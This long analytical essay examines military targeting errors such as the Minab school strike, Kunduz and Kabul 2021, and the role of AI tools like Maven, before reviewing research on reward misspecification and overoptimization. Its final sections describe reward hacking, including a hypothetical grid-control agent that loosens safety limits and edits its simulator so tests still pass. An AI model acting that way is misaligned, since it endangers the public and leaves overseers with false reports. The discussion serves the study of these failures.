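Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered an investigation led by an Air Force general from outside the command. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since. Cohen also found that the military had skipped the last of the three stages in which analysts normally assess damage after a strike. The first two took less than a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency would usually review all the relevant images and other intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered that review.

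An American official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced the third stage because the strike needed to be investigated by people with no connection to agencies that might have had a part in it. This is a fair point, since the Defense Intelligence Agency runs both MIDB and MARS and would have been examining its own records. Cohen's sources replied that the two reviews could have run at the same time. They suspected that Pentagon leaders feared an embarrassing result, because a year earlier the agency had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

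Secrecy also had a practical drawback. While it was still bombing Iran, Central Command shared what investigators learned in their interviews with only a handful of officers. American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, according to O'Connor. If other entries on the target list were as old as the one for Minab, the people working through it had the greatest need to know how the mistake had happened.

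In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026). Trump said that month that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had told staff to hold the report until after the elections of 3 November, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026). The elections passed without the report being released.

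### Whether AI was a cause

Within days of the strike, many people blamed AI. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. It was therefore reasonable to ask whether AI had selected the school.

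Albergotti's sources said in March that people were to blame. They said Maven's AI mostly helps to find new or moving targets, while the compound in Minab would have been on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades. These sources were mainly describing how the military usually works, but later reports about the old database entry support them, as does the *Washington Post*'s finding that the school was on an American target list. The claim about Claude's 1,000 suggestions does not necessarily contradict them, because software can suggest a target by moving it up a list that people wrote years before.

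Albergotti went further and argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software could have compared old and new images of the whole compound or found the school with a simple internet search. That is plausible, given how much was public, but it describes a check that the military could have set up. The military already had Maven, and the system as it stood in February did not catch the error.

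Six months later, Bloomberg published the most detailed account so far of the unreleased inquiry, in which officials involved in the review listed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI among the causes. According to Erfan's summary, over-reliance on AI meant that staff used Maven to save time, and some people at Central Command expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about a site. Maven gave no warning about Minab.

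In the usual experiments on automation bias, a person accepts a machine's wrong answer. Here the machine apparently gave no answer about whether the target record was correct, and people took the lack of a warning as reassurance. The lack of a warning is reassuring only if the machine would have flagged a bad record. Suppose 2% of the targets on a list are wrong. If software finds 80% of these and never raises a false alarm, only about 0.4% of the targets it passes are wrong. If it does not check the records, the figure is still 2%. An officer who believes the first when the second is true will underestimate the share of wrong targets by a factor of about five, even if the software works as designed.

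Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first statement is a reasonable description of a contractor's job. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, some users thought Maven was identifying such deficiencies. In that case, each side left checking the data to the other, much as the offices that handled the Belgrade target had in 1999.

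After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". The change suggests that Palantir thought such a check was feasible, as Albergotti's sources had said. Erfan treats it as a repair of the fault that killed the children, but an improvement after an accident does not prove that the earlier product was defective. Nobody has published tests of the new features.

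Erfan's headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", goes too far. In Bloomberg's account, over-reliance on AI was one of several causes, and over-reliance is a mistake made by the people using the AI. The published evidence does not show that AI put the school on the list or created the false entry. It gives some support to the claim that AI made people less careful, but that support comes from unnamed officials describing a report that outsiders cannot read.

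### Baker's argument

Baker argues that talk about chatbots and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, hid an institutional failure. People let a database entry go out of date, and the military had built a targeting process so fast that it left them little chance to notice the error.

The dates support the first part of this. The false entry was at least ten years old, and the analyst's note got lost in 2019, five years before Palantir added a language model to Maven. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude from the system in January, the entry for Minab would still have been false in February. Alignment in the narrow sense would not have helped much either. The commanders wanted to destroy a naval base, and an AI system that fully shared this aim would still have needed to learn that one of the buildings was a school.

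It is less clear that the argument about chatbots hid anything. The *New York Times* reported on the outdated data on 11 March, less than two weeks after the strike, and NPR (2026) reported the same day that the building had once been part of the base. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress then asked Hegseth about the protection of civilians as well as the use of AI. People who wanted the institutional explanation could find it early. Baker may still be right that asking which company's model the Pentagon had used drew attention away from who maintained its database, but that is hard to measure.

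His point about speed explains only part of the failure. Reviewers also passed the site repeatedly between 2019 and the end of 2025, when no war was rushing them. Speed became a problem in the last days, when staff knew the data was old but had no time to update it. More time would probably have helped then, because analysts were already working through the list and new pictures of the schoolyard existed, including a satellite image from December 2025 that showed people gathered there.

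Baker also separates AI from institutions too sharply. The military chose to use Maven to increase the number of strikes, and Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the main purpose of such systems is now to generate as many targets as possible. If staff then relied on the software for a check it did not perform, that was an institutional failure in which AI played a part. Bloomberg's September report therefore adds to Baker's explanation more than it contradicts it.

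Nobody has made public whether warnings about the Iranian data reached the people preparing the strikes. CNN's sources said MIDB and MARS both contained such warnings, while Bloomberg's said people at Central Command were waiting for Maven to raise one. Commanders may have seen the databases' warnings and overridden them, in which case the software made little difference. But if the warnings never appeared on the screens of the people preparing the strikes, the way the Pentagon had connected Maven to its databases was one of the reasons the school stayed on the list.

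## How often target data is the cause, and two strikes that had other causes

Because of false records, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy and, on the best available evidence, an American missile hit the school in Minab. Those strikes became famous because of the mistakes behind them, so they can't show how common such mistakes are. To find out, someone has to check what a large number of strikes hit, including the forgotten ones.

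### One wrong building in 900

In July 1999, about six weeks after the bombing of Yugoslavia ended, Hamre told the House committee that the air forces had attacked more than 900 targets with over 24,000 bombs and missiles. He listed 30 incidents of unintended damage.

| What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The weapon hit its target but also killed civilians | 10 |
| Someone identified the wrong target | 3 |
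| Equipment failed | 2 |
| Either human error or equipment failure, not yet determined | 14 |
| Planners placed a legitimate target in the wrong building (the embassy) | 1 |

The first row includes a passenger train that reached a railway bridge at the same moment as a guided bomb. The embassy has its own row because Hamre knew of no similar case.

By this count, false target data caused one incident in 30. Adding the three other misidentifications makes four in 30, or 13%. If all 14 unexplained incidents were also misidentifications, which is unlikely, the share would be 60%. The count is weak evidence because the review had started only the month before and almost half the causes were missing.

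Hamre also said that the system for locating targets had worked 99.9% of the time, or all but one time in 900. The true error rate was probably higher, because staff can count only the mistakes they discover. The Pentagon knew within hours that it had hit an embassy. If the same faulty method had sent the bomber to an empty office, the planners might have recorded a success. If staff discover one in five wrong buildings, a single known case suggests about five in all, or one in 180.

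Because of chance, one mistake in 900 targets would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 160, even if staff had discovered every mistake. The 900 targets also included easier cases, such as refineries. If only 90 had been city offices, the rate of known mistakes for those offices would be one in 90.

### The Pentagon's casualty files

A much larger set of records comes from the American-led air war against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. Azmat Khan, a reporter for the *New York Times*, sued for the military's internal assessments of reported civilian casualties and obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866. They cover strikes from September 2014 to January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning it considered the strike more likely than not to have harmed civilians.

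Khan's Civilian Casualty Files (2021), reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, compared these assessments with evidence from the ground. In 35 of the credible cases, the newspaper found the exact point of impact and interviewed survivors and witnesses.

| Factor | Share of cases in the military's records | Share of cases at sites the newspaper visited | Share of deaths and injuries at those sites |
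|---|---|---|---|
| The military mistook civilians for fighters | 4% | 17% | Nearly a third |
| The military did not notice civilians | About 20% | 37% | Nearly three quarters |
| Someone entered the area after the crew fired | More than half | Not given | Not given |
| The target set off further explosions | Not given | Not given | Half |

One strike can involve several factors, so the columns do not add up to 100%. The 17% is imprecise. If it refers to the 35 cases, it is six strikes, and chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 8% to 33%.

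The newspaper gave no separate figure for false or outdated target data. The misidentifications must include some of those cases, but they also include cases in which the file was blank and someone misread a video. Hathaway and Khan (2024) describe one such case in *“Mistakes” in War*. In November 2016, a special operations team north of Raqqa saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for explosive material. The team hit a truck that had left the compound, saw what looked like a second explosion, and took this as proof. Analysts later concluded that a nearby wall had reflected the first blast and that the compound was more likely a cotton gin.

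A March 2017 strike on Tabqa, in Syria, is closer to the Minab case. It killed at least 10 civilians. The military's review found that the intelligence on each of two targets, both supposedly ISIS headquarters, consisted of a single report from months earlier. The file on one building included a warning that there was "insufficient" evidence that only ISIS used it. The planners had plenty of time, because commanders had delayed striking the targets until allied troops were ready to enter the city. At the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was as common in strikes planned far ahead as in hurried ones.

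How often target data is to blame depends partly on what counts as target data. A target folder also describes the target's surroundings, and that description can be wrong even when the target is correctly identified. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, based on American planning. The factory was real, but the planners had listed a shed as the nearest civilian concern, and their model predicted no civilian deaths. Displaced families had recently moved into empty houses in the industrial zone, and as many as 70 people died when the explosives in the factory went off.

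Bad data seems to explain a small minority of the known incidents if it means only that the record names the wrong building. If it also includes files that are wrong about who is nearby, it explains many more, including a large part of the second row of the table. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, point out that an estimate of civilian harm describes one moment, and that militaries had no standard way to check whether anything had changed before the strike. Such an estimate can be out of date within hours.

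### Why official counts miss wrong targets

A military that bombs a house in the belief that it is a headquarters will tend to count the people inside as fighters, so the false belief also distorts its report on the strike. On 6 January 2017, a strike on a supposed headquarters for foreign fighters in Mosul killed 16 civilians and left a nearby ISIS house untouched. Assessors rejected a report of civilian deaths after watching 82 seconds of video and seeing none. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of questions from the *New York Times*.

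Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department, explained in PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS* that nobody can tell from the air who was inside a building. Someone has to go there, and in the 1,311 assessments investigators visited a site only once. The 2003 strikes on Iraqi leaders posed the same difficulty.

Reviewers also dismissed reports because their own data was poor. They dropped a claim of about 30 deaths in the Mosul neighbourhood of Siha because they could not find the place, according to GIJN's *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*. Reporters found it on Google Maps as "Sihah".

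Official counts of civilian harm are far lower than outside ones. Airwars, a British group that collects reports of civilian harm, attributes at least 8,198 civilian deaths to the coalition, which has admitted 1,437 casualties. Khan and a sociologist had earlier examined 103 air strikes in one part of northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed a civilian, a rate GIJN puts at 31 times the Pentagon's. Older wars are no better documented. In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis report for the Joint Staff, Lewis found reliable figures for Afghanistan only from 2009, the war's eighth year, and no Defense Department assessment for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

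Undercounting probably hides misidentifications more than other errors, which would make their share of recorded errors too low. A crew often sees on video that a man has pushed a cart into the blast area, but when it has the wrong house, everything on the video looks as expected. Lewis and a colleague wrote in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs that they expected the military to undercount misidentifications systematically because it had so few troops on the ground.

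### Misidentification in Afghanistan

The figure was much higher where troops could reach the site. In a 2018 report for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, Lewis found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan. Commanders had assumed that nearly all the victims were bystanders near a genuine target, which is partly why their early attempts to reduce the harm failed.

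CNA's analysts reconstructed incidents from operational records and investigations, adding press and civil society reports where they could. By 2022 they had studied about 2,000 incidents from several wars. Lewis and Ilachinski divide misidentifications into two groups. In a *misperception*, someone mistakes civilians for a threat. In a *misassociation*, someone attaches correct information about a real target to the wrong people, for instance when a drone crew loses track of a fighter's car and follows a similar one.

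Misassociation resembles the embassy bombing, since the information about the target is sound but is linked to the wrong place. Lewis and Ilachinski don't say how many cases fall into each group, but Lewis's examples from Afghanistan are mostly misperceptions. In May 2011, soldiers in Kunar province, who had been attacked every day for a week, saw four figures moving rocks on a ridge, one with what looked like a weapon. They fired in self-defence, killing one girl and wounding others. The girls had been cutting grass with sickles, and no database error was involved.

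In another case, in Uruzgan in February 2010, analysts watching a drone's video correctly reported children in a group of vehicles, but the drone's crew did not pass this on to the troops deciding whether to attack. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

Misidentification's share of incidents, half in Afghanistan but 4% in Iraq and Syria, differs too much to be easily explained by undercounting alone. Suppose that 17 of every 100 incidents in Iraq and Syria were misidentifications, as at the sites the newspaper visited, and that the military recorded all of the other 83. To arrive at 4%, it would have had to miss 13 or 14 of the 17, which is believable for an organisation that hardly ever visited a site. If 50 of every 100 were misidentifications, as in Afghanistan, it would have had to miss 48 of them, which is harder to believe.

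The two wars were also fought differently. Soldiers in Afghanistan often fired at people who seemed to threaten them, which gives many chances for misperception, while most of the strikes in Iraq and Syria came from the air. Several reports repeat the figure of one half, but it comes from the work of Lewis and CNA. A reasonable guess is that misidentification of all kinds causes between a sixth and a half of incidents, and that false target records cause only some of those.

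### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship, a large aircraft that circles its target while firing, attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity which ran it, had sent the hospital's coordinates to American and NATO headquarters four days earlier. The military had entered them correctly in its no-strike list.

The coordinates of the intended target were correct too. Afghan troops believed insurgents had occupied a former intelligence headquarters about 400 metres from the hospital, and they wanted air support against it. In *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, Campbell (2015), who commanded the American forces in Afghanistan and had ordered the investigation, described what happened next.

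The gunship took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, so the crew had neither a normal briefing nor the no-strike list. On the way, a fault cut off the aircraft's video and electronic messages. Near Kunduz, the crew thought someone had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles away, where the aircraft's sensors were less accurate. When they entered the correct coordinates, the system pointed to an empty field more than 300 metres from the headquarters.

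The crew looked for a large building nearby and found the hospital, which roughly matched the description from the ground. When the aircraft later returned to its usual orbit, the system pointed to the right building, but the crew trusted the description over the system, which is the reverse of automation bias.

One minute before firing, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. The staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. The attack began at 2:08 a.m. MSF telephoned Bagram at 2:20, but the Americans did not understand what they had done until 2:37, after the gunship had stopped firing.

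Campbell reported 30 deaths. Doctors Without Borders (MSF) later put the number at 42, including 14 of its staff. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* gives both figures and notes that nobody had independently verified the higher one. The military investigated itself, as it did after Minab, but far more thoroughly than in most cases in Khan's files. Its team visited the hospital and interviewed more than 65 witnesses, including hospital staff. The team found that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital, though Campbell concluded that some had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict.

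A more capable weapon system would probably have saved the hospital, because a sensor that stayed accurate at eight miles would have shown the crew the correct building from the start. The records were already correct, so improving them would not have helped.

A computer could also have made the check at Bagram, since it can compare one pair of coordinates with a list almost instantly. Campbell named the lack of a single system for checking targets against the no-strike list as one of the failures. The military responded by loading the list onto aircraft before take-off, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016). That would have given the crew the list they lacked, but the staff at Bagram already had it and still missed the match. An automatic alarm would be safer than a list that someone has to remember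 to consult. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that recognises a red cross or red crescent in an image, but this would not have helped at Kunduz, where the crew could see no such symbol at night.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone fired a missile at a car in a Kabul courtyard.

 The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American charity. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

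The Americans were looking for a member of the Islamic State's Afghan branch who they believed was driving a car with explosives. A drone followed Ahmadi's car. According to Hathaway and Khan, the military's investigation found that analysts took ordinary acts as signs of a plot. Someone loaded a package "gingerly", the car stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, and someone opened and shut a gate behind it. GIJN reports that Ahmadi had collected a laptop for his boss and filled water canisters for his family.

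Acts like these are weak evidence, and how convincing they seem depends on what the observer already believes. Suppose the three acts are independent and each is twice as likely from a bomber as from anyone else. Together they multiply the odds by eight. An analyst who starts with a one in 1,000 chance that a given car carries a bomb should end up below 1%, while one who starts at 50% should end up at about 89% after watching the same video. The acts may have been no more likely from a bomber than from anyone else, in which case they should not have changed anyone's mind.

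The analysts formed their false belief while watching Ahmadi, so nobody could have corrected it by updating a database in advance. Bad data may still have contributed. After the Pentagon admitted the mistake, it defended the strike by saying that Ahmadi had parked beside an ISIS safe house. The *New York Times* showed that the building was a family home. If the analysts already thought it was a safe house before the strike, they would have been more suspicious of anyone who stopped there.

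RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) identifies a second error, that the military did not see children outside the frame of the drone's video. This error was separate from the mistake about Ahmadi. The children would have been in danger even if he had been a bomber, and the crew might have held their fire if they had seen the children, even while wrongly believing he was one.

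Better equipment could have helped with the second error and perhaps a little with the first. According to *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles 2025), the Air Force's inspector general concluded that a lack of high-resolution video played a role. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest software that monitors the area around a target and warns the crew when someone enters it. But sharper video of a man loading a canister would not show what was inside. Ahmadi's colleagues knew what he was loading, and his office had security footage of him.

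An analyst who cannot ask the colleagues needs at least to know how often innocent people do the same things. From 2009, NATO forces in Afghanistan put more effort into recording normal civilian activity before an operation, so they would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. They also revised their rules for air strikes and checkpoints. Civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, and CNA found no apparent loss of mission effectiveness or troop safety. Because the forces made these changes together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing what was normal.

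## Experiments with learning systems given flawed rewards or labels

Researchers can specify a flawed goal, keep it fixed, train learning systems of increasing ability on it, and measure what happens to the true goal, which they withhold from the systems. Nobody can run a similar experiment on an air strike by repeating it with a better weapon and the same false record.

Many of these experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to increase that score. *Reward misspecification*, the equivalent of a wrong proxy in these systems, means that the reward differs from what the designers want.

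### Better drivers, worse traffic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: motorway traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some of the rewards gave too little weight to an undesirable effect. Others replaced what mattered with something similar, and one measured traffic on only part of the road. They trained neural networks of several sizes on each reward, the largest between a hundred and ten thousand times as big as the smallest.

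Larger networks did worse at the true goal under five of the nine rewards, and in four of those cases the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

In the clearest case, a network controls a car that has to join a motorway full of simulated human drivers. The true goal was a short average journey, but the network's reward was average speed. Small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large networks stopped their car on the slip road and left it there. In an invented example, 20 cars travel along 900 metres of road. If the last car merges, everyone drives at 18 metres per second and arrives after 50 seconds. If it waits on the slip road for ten minutes, the other 19 drive at 20 metres per second. The average speed of all 20 cars during the wait is then 19 metres per second instead of 18, but the average journey takes 75 seconds instead of 50.

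A reward can fail in this way even if it usually agrees with the true goal. The reward and the goal tended to move in opposite directions at this junction, but they were positively correlated in most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, and large networks still exploited the difference. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such a reward as a weighted mix of true quality and an irrelevant feature. If quality has 60% of the weight, an answer with quality 0.9 and feature value 0.1 scores 0.58, while an answer with quality 0.5 and feature value 0.9 scores 0.66. A system that picks the highest score therefore picks the worse answer.

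Capabilities other than size also affected the true reward. It fell when Pan and colleagues gave the traffic network finer control of its car, and fell slightly when they gave the epidemic network better information about infections. Under one of the Atari rewards, which is not among the five, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Two of the five failures are easier to dispute than the traffic results because they depend on whose goal counts as the true one. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues call this a failure because they took the true goal to be low cost for a patient with little money, yet many patients would prefer the larger network's treatment. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network restricted social contact earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and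 average restrictions low. It did badly only on political cost, which its reward left out.

The sudden drops are a problem for testing, because a developer who tried only small networks would have seen no sign of them. Pan and colleagues also tested software that compares a new network's actions with those of a trusted one and flags suspicious differences. Each version they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

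### The rise and fall of the true reward

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot trains on the reward model's scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when this training goes too far in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced human judges, who would have cost too much, with a large reward model and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels.

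*Best-of-n* optimises against a proxy by generating *n* answers to a question and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge, so the gold model's scores for riddles are imperfect too.

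Averaged over many questions, the results followed a simple curve:

R = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the original system, and *d* measures how far the optimisation has shifted the system's answers. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, that divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The number α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement slows and reverses.

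With the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 10 answers gives a divergence of 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40, so *d* is 1.18. The gain is 1.18 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 1.18), or about 0.67 standard deviations of the gold score.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Gain in gold reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

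The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers instead of 147 loses a third of the gain, though the result is still better than no selection. The average proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score will not notice the decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. For reinforcement learning they found a different curve, R = *d*(α − β ln *d*), with its own values of α and β. It peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls more gently than the best-of-n curve. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the gain is 0.74 at the peak and still 0.45 at twice that distance, whereas the best-of-n gain falls to zero at twice its own peak distance.

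Random mistakes in the proxy would not make the gold reward fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a high score is partly luck but still indicates a better answer. When the gold score and the noise have equal variances, each extra point of proxy score corresponds to half a point of gold on average. For the gold reward to fall, the mistakes have to get worse among unusual answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and optimisation will push answers to lengths where longer is no longer better.

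The decline was no worse in a more capable chatbot. Gao and colleagues compared systems with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. Although they compared only two sizes, the result suggests that the damage came from the amount of search and not from the general ability of the system doing it. In Pan's simulations, by contrast, a network's size may have determined which strategies it could find.

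*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the earlier curve for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, when GPT-4's verdicts are treated as the truth. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which is some evidence that greater capability helps.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to test how much additional comparison data would help. The highest achievable gold reward grew roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log *M*) by only about a quarter. The exact formula is uncertain, since plain log *M* fitted the smallest proxies about as well, but growth is very slow under either. More data lets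 developers optimise further before the gold reward declines, but even small gains require much more data.

All of these studies used a model in place of human judges. They measure how badly a proxy imitates its judge, but not any gap between what human judges choose and what they want.

### Wrong labels and labels for the wrong thing

Wrong labels can mislead a system even when it isn't searching for high scores. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for labeling mistakes in ten datasets commonly used to test AI systems. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two datasets with the most flags. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the figure was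 about 6%, and a closer check by experts suggested nearly 20%.

Northcutt and colleagues then tested 34 image-recognition networks on the ImageNet photographs whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first when scored against the original, wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last place to first. The networks had not trained on the test labels, so the researchers thought it plausible that the larger ones had learned the same systematic mistakes from the training labels, but they did not determine the cause.

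The method used to correct the labels may explain part of the reversal. The software flagged ImageNet labels using the predictions of ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, and a photograph counted as corrected only if the workers preferred the software's suggestion to the original label. This favours networks that classify photographs similarly to ResNet-50, which itself came second on the corrected labels. But this bias does not easily explain why the same pattern appeared in a second dataset, where a small network beat a larger one from the same family.

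Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking on the full test set, where larger networks were still better overall because most labels were right. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled photographs rose from 2.9% to about 9%. Wrong labels therefore reduce the advantage of a more capable network, but reverse it only when there are enough of them.

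A label can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's cost as a stand-in for illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them than on equally ill white patients, so at any given score they were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

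According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the software predicted costs equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy on costs would not have revealed a problem. More accuracy could even have made things worse for some patients. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 and the other, who has trouble getting to a clinic, will cost $6,000. The programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000. It would sometimes admit the second patient by accident if its predictions were often wrong by $3,000, but never if they were perfect.

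*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the percentages come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so they may not apply elsewhere. The problem was fairly simple to fix once someone had found it, and Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a version of the algorithm that was fairer and more accurate.

### From a bad measure to catastrophe

The damage in these experiments was limited. Some researchers expect far greater damage if very capable systems pursue badly chosen objectives, a worry that the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this worry mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They start with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food did too.

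In one model, people value several attributes, but the objective includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources, so a system can improve the ones in its objective by taking resources from the rest. For example, the designers of a program that recommends content care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100.

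Suppose the four values start at 2, 2, 6.8 and 6.8, for a total of about 17.6, and the objective includes only the first two. As the program raises those two to 5 each, the others fall to 5 and the total reaches its maximum of 20. If the program continues, it ends with about 7.1 for each of the first two and 0 for the others, a total of about 14.1. The program's score on its objective rises throughout, from 4 to about 14.1, while the true value, the total of all four, rises and then falls, as in Gao's experiments.

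The loss in this example stops once the neglected values reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need stronger premises to prove that it can grow without limit. The objective must leave out something people value, and nobody may revise the objective. Improving one attribute must eventually require losses in other attributes that outweigh the gain, and at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall very far. The system must also be powerful enough to keep pushing its score towards the maximum, with nobody to stop it.

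The conclusion changes without some of these premises. If the system leaves the unmentioned attributes as they are, a suitable objective produces real gains. Revising the objective often enough also produces real gains, provided that the system wastes no resources and does not change the world too fast for people to react, as Wiener worried machines might.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a newer version of the argument, which applies to objectives that depend only on outcomes, such as a reward for curing cancer by whatever method works. They define catastrophe as a result below a threshold no higher than what a system would achieve by acting blindly. Acting blindly is fairly safe in their model because doing great harm takes skill.

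One example is a programming agent that runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing tests in a simulator. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This makes a serious blackout much more likely. The designers could forbid this trick once they had thought of it, but there are too many others to list.

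Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information a safe objective must contain. The limit is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designers must describe before one of them is likely to be achievable. If each outcome is achievable in only one situation in a million, the designers must describe about a million outcomes.

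The main question is whether a system can generalise. The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, but anyone who knows that a blackout is bad in January can guess that it is bad in July. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the limit remains high, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same situations. That seems right for narrow groups. But a broad group, such as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt", is achievable in almost any situation, and an objective that captured it would need far less information.

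The theorem therefore does not settle whether training can produce objectives that capture such broad categories without loopholes. The tornado answer and the parked car are evidence that loopholes are easy to leave. But Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking, or exploiting such loopholes, have been benign and that designers could usually fix the objective. They also prove that even a poor objective can be useful if something limits how hard the system optimises it.

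### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The argument for catastrophe assumes that a capable system will pursue its wrong goal steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how steady the errors of AI models are. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the spread of its answers around that average over many attempts at the same task. The researchers call variance divided by total error the *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

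In these terms, the error in the embassy bombing was almost entirely bias. The location was wrong by about 300 metres, so bias² is about 90,000 square metres. If the bombs scattered by about 16 metres, as in the al-Mansur example, the variance is about 256 square metres and the error-incoherence is 0.3%. If the crew had aimed at the right building but the bombs had scattered by 300 metres, the total error would have been about the same, but the error-incoherence would have been 100%.

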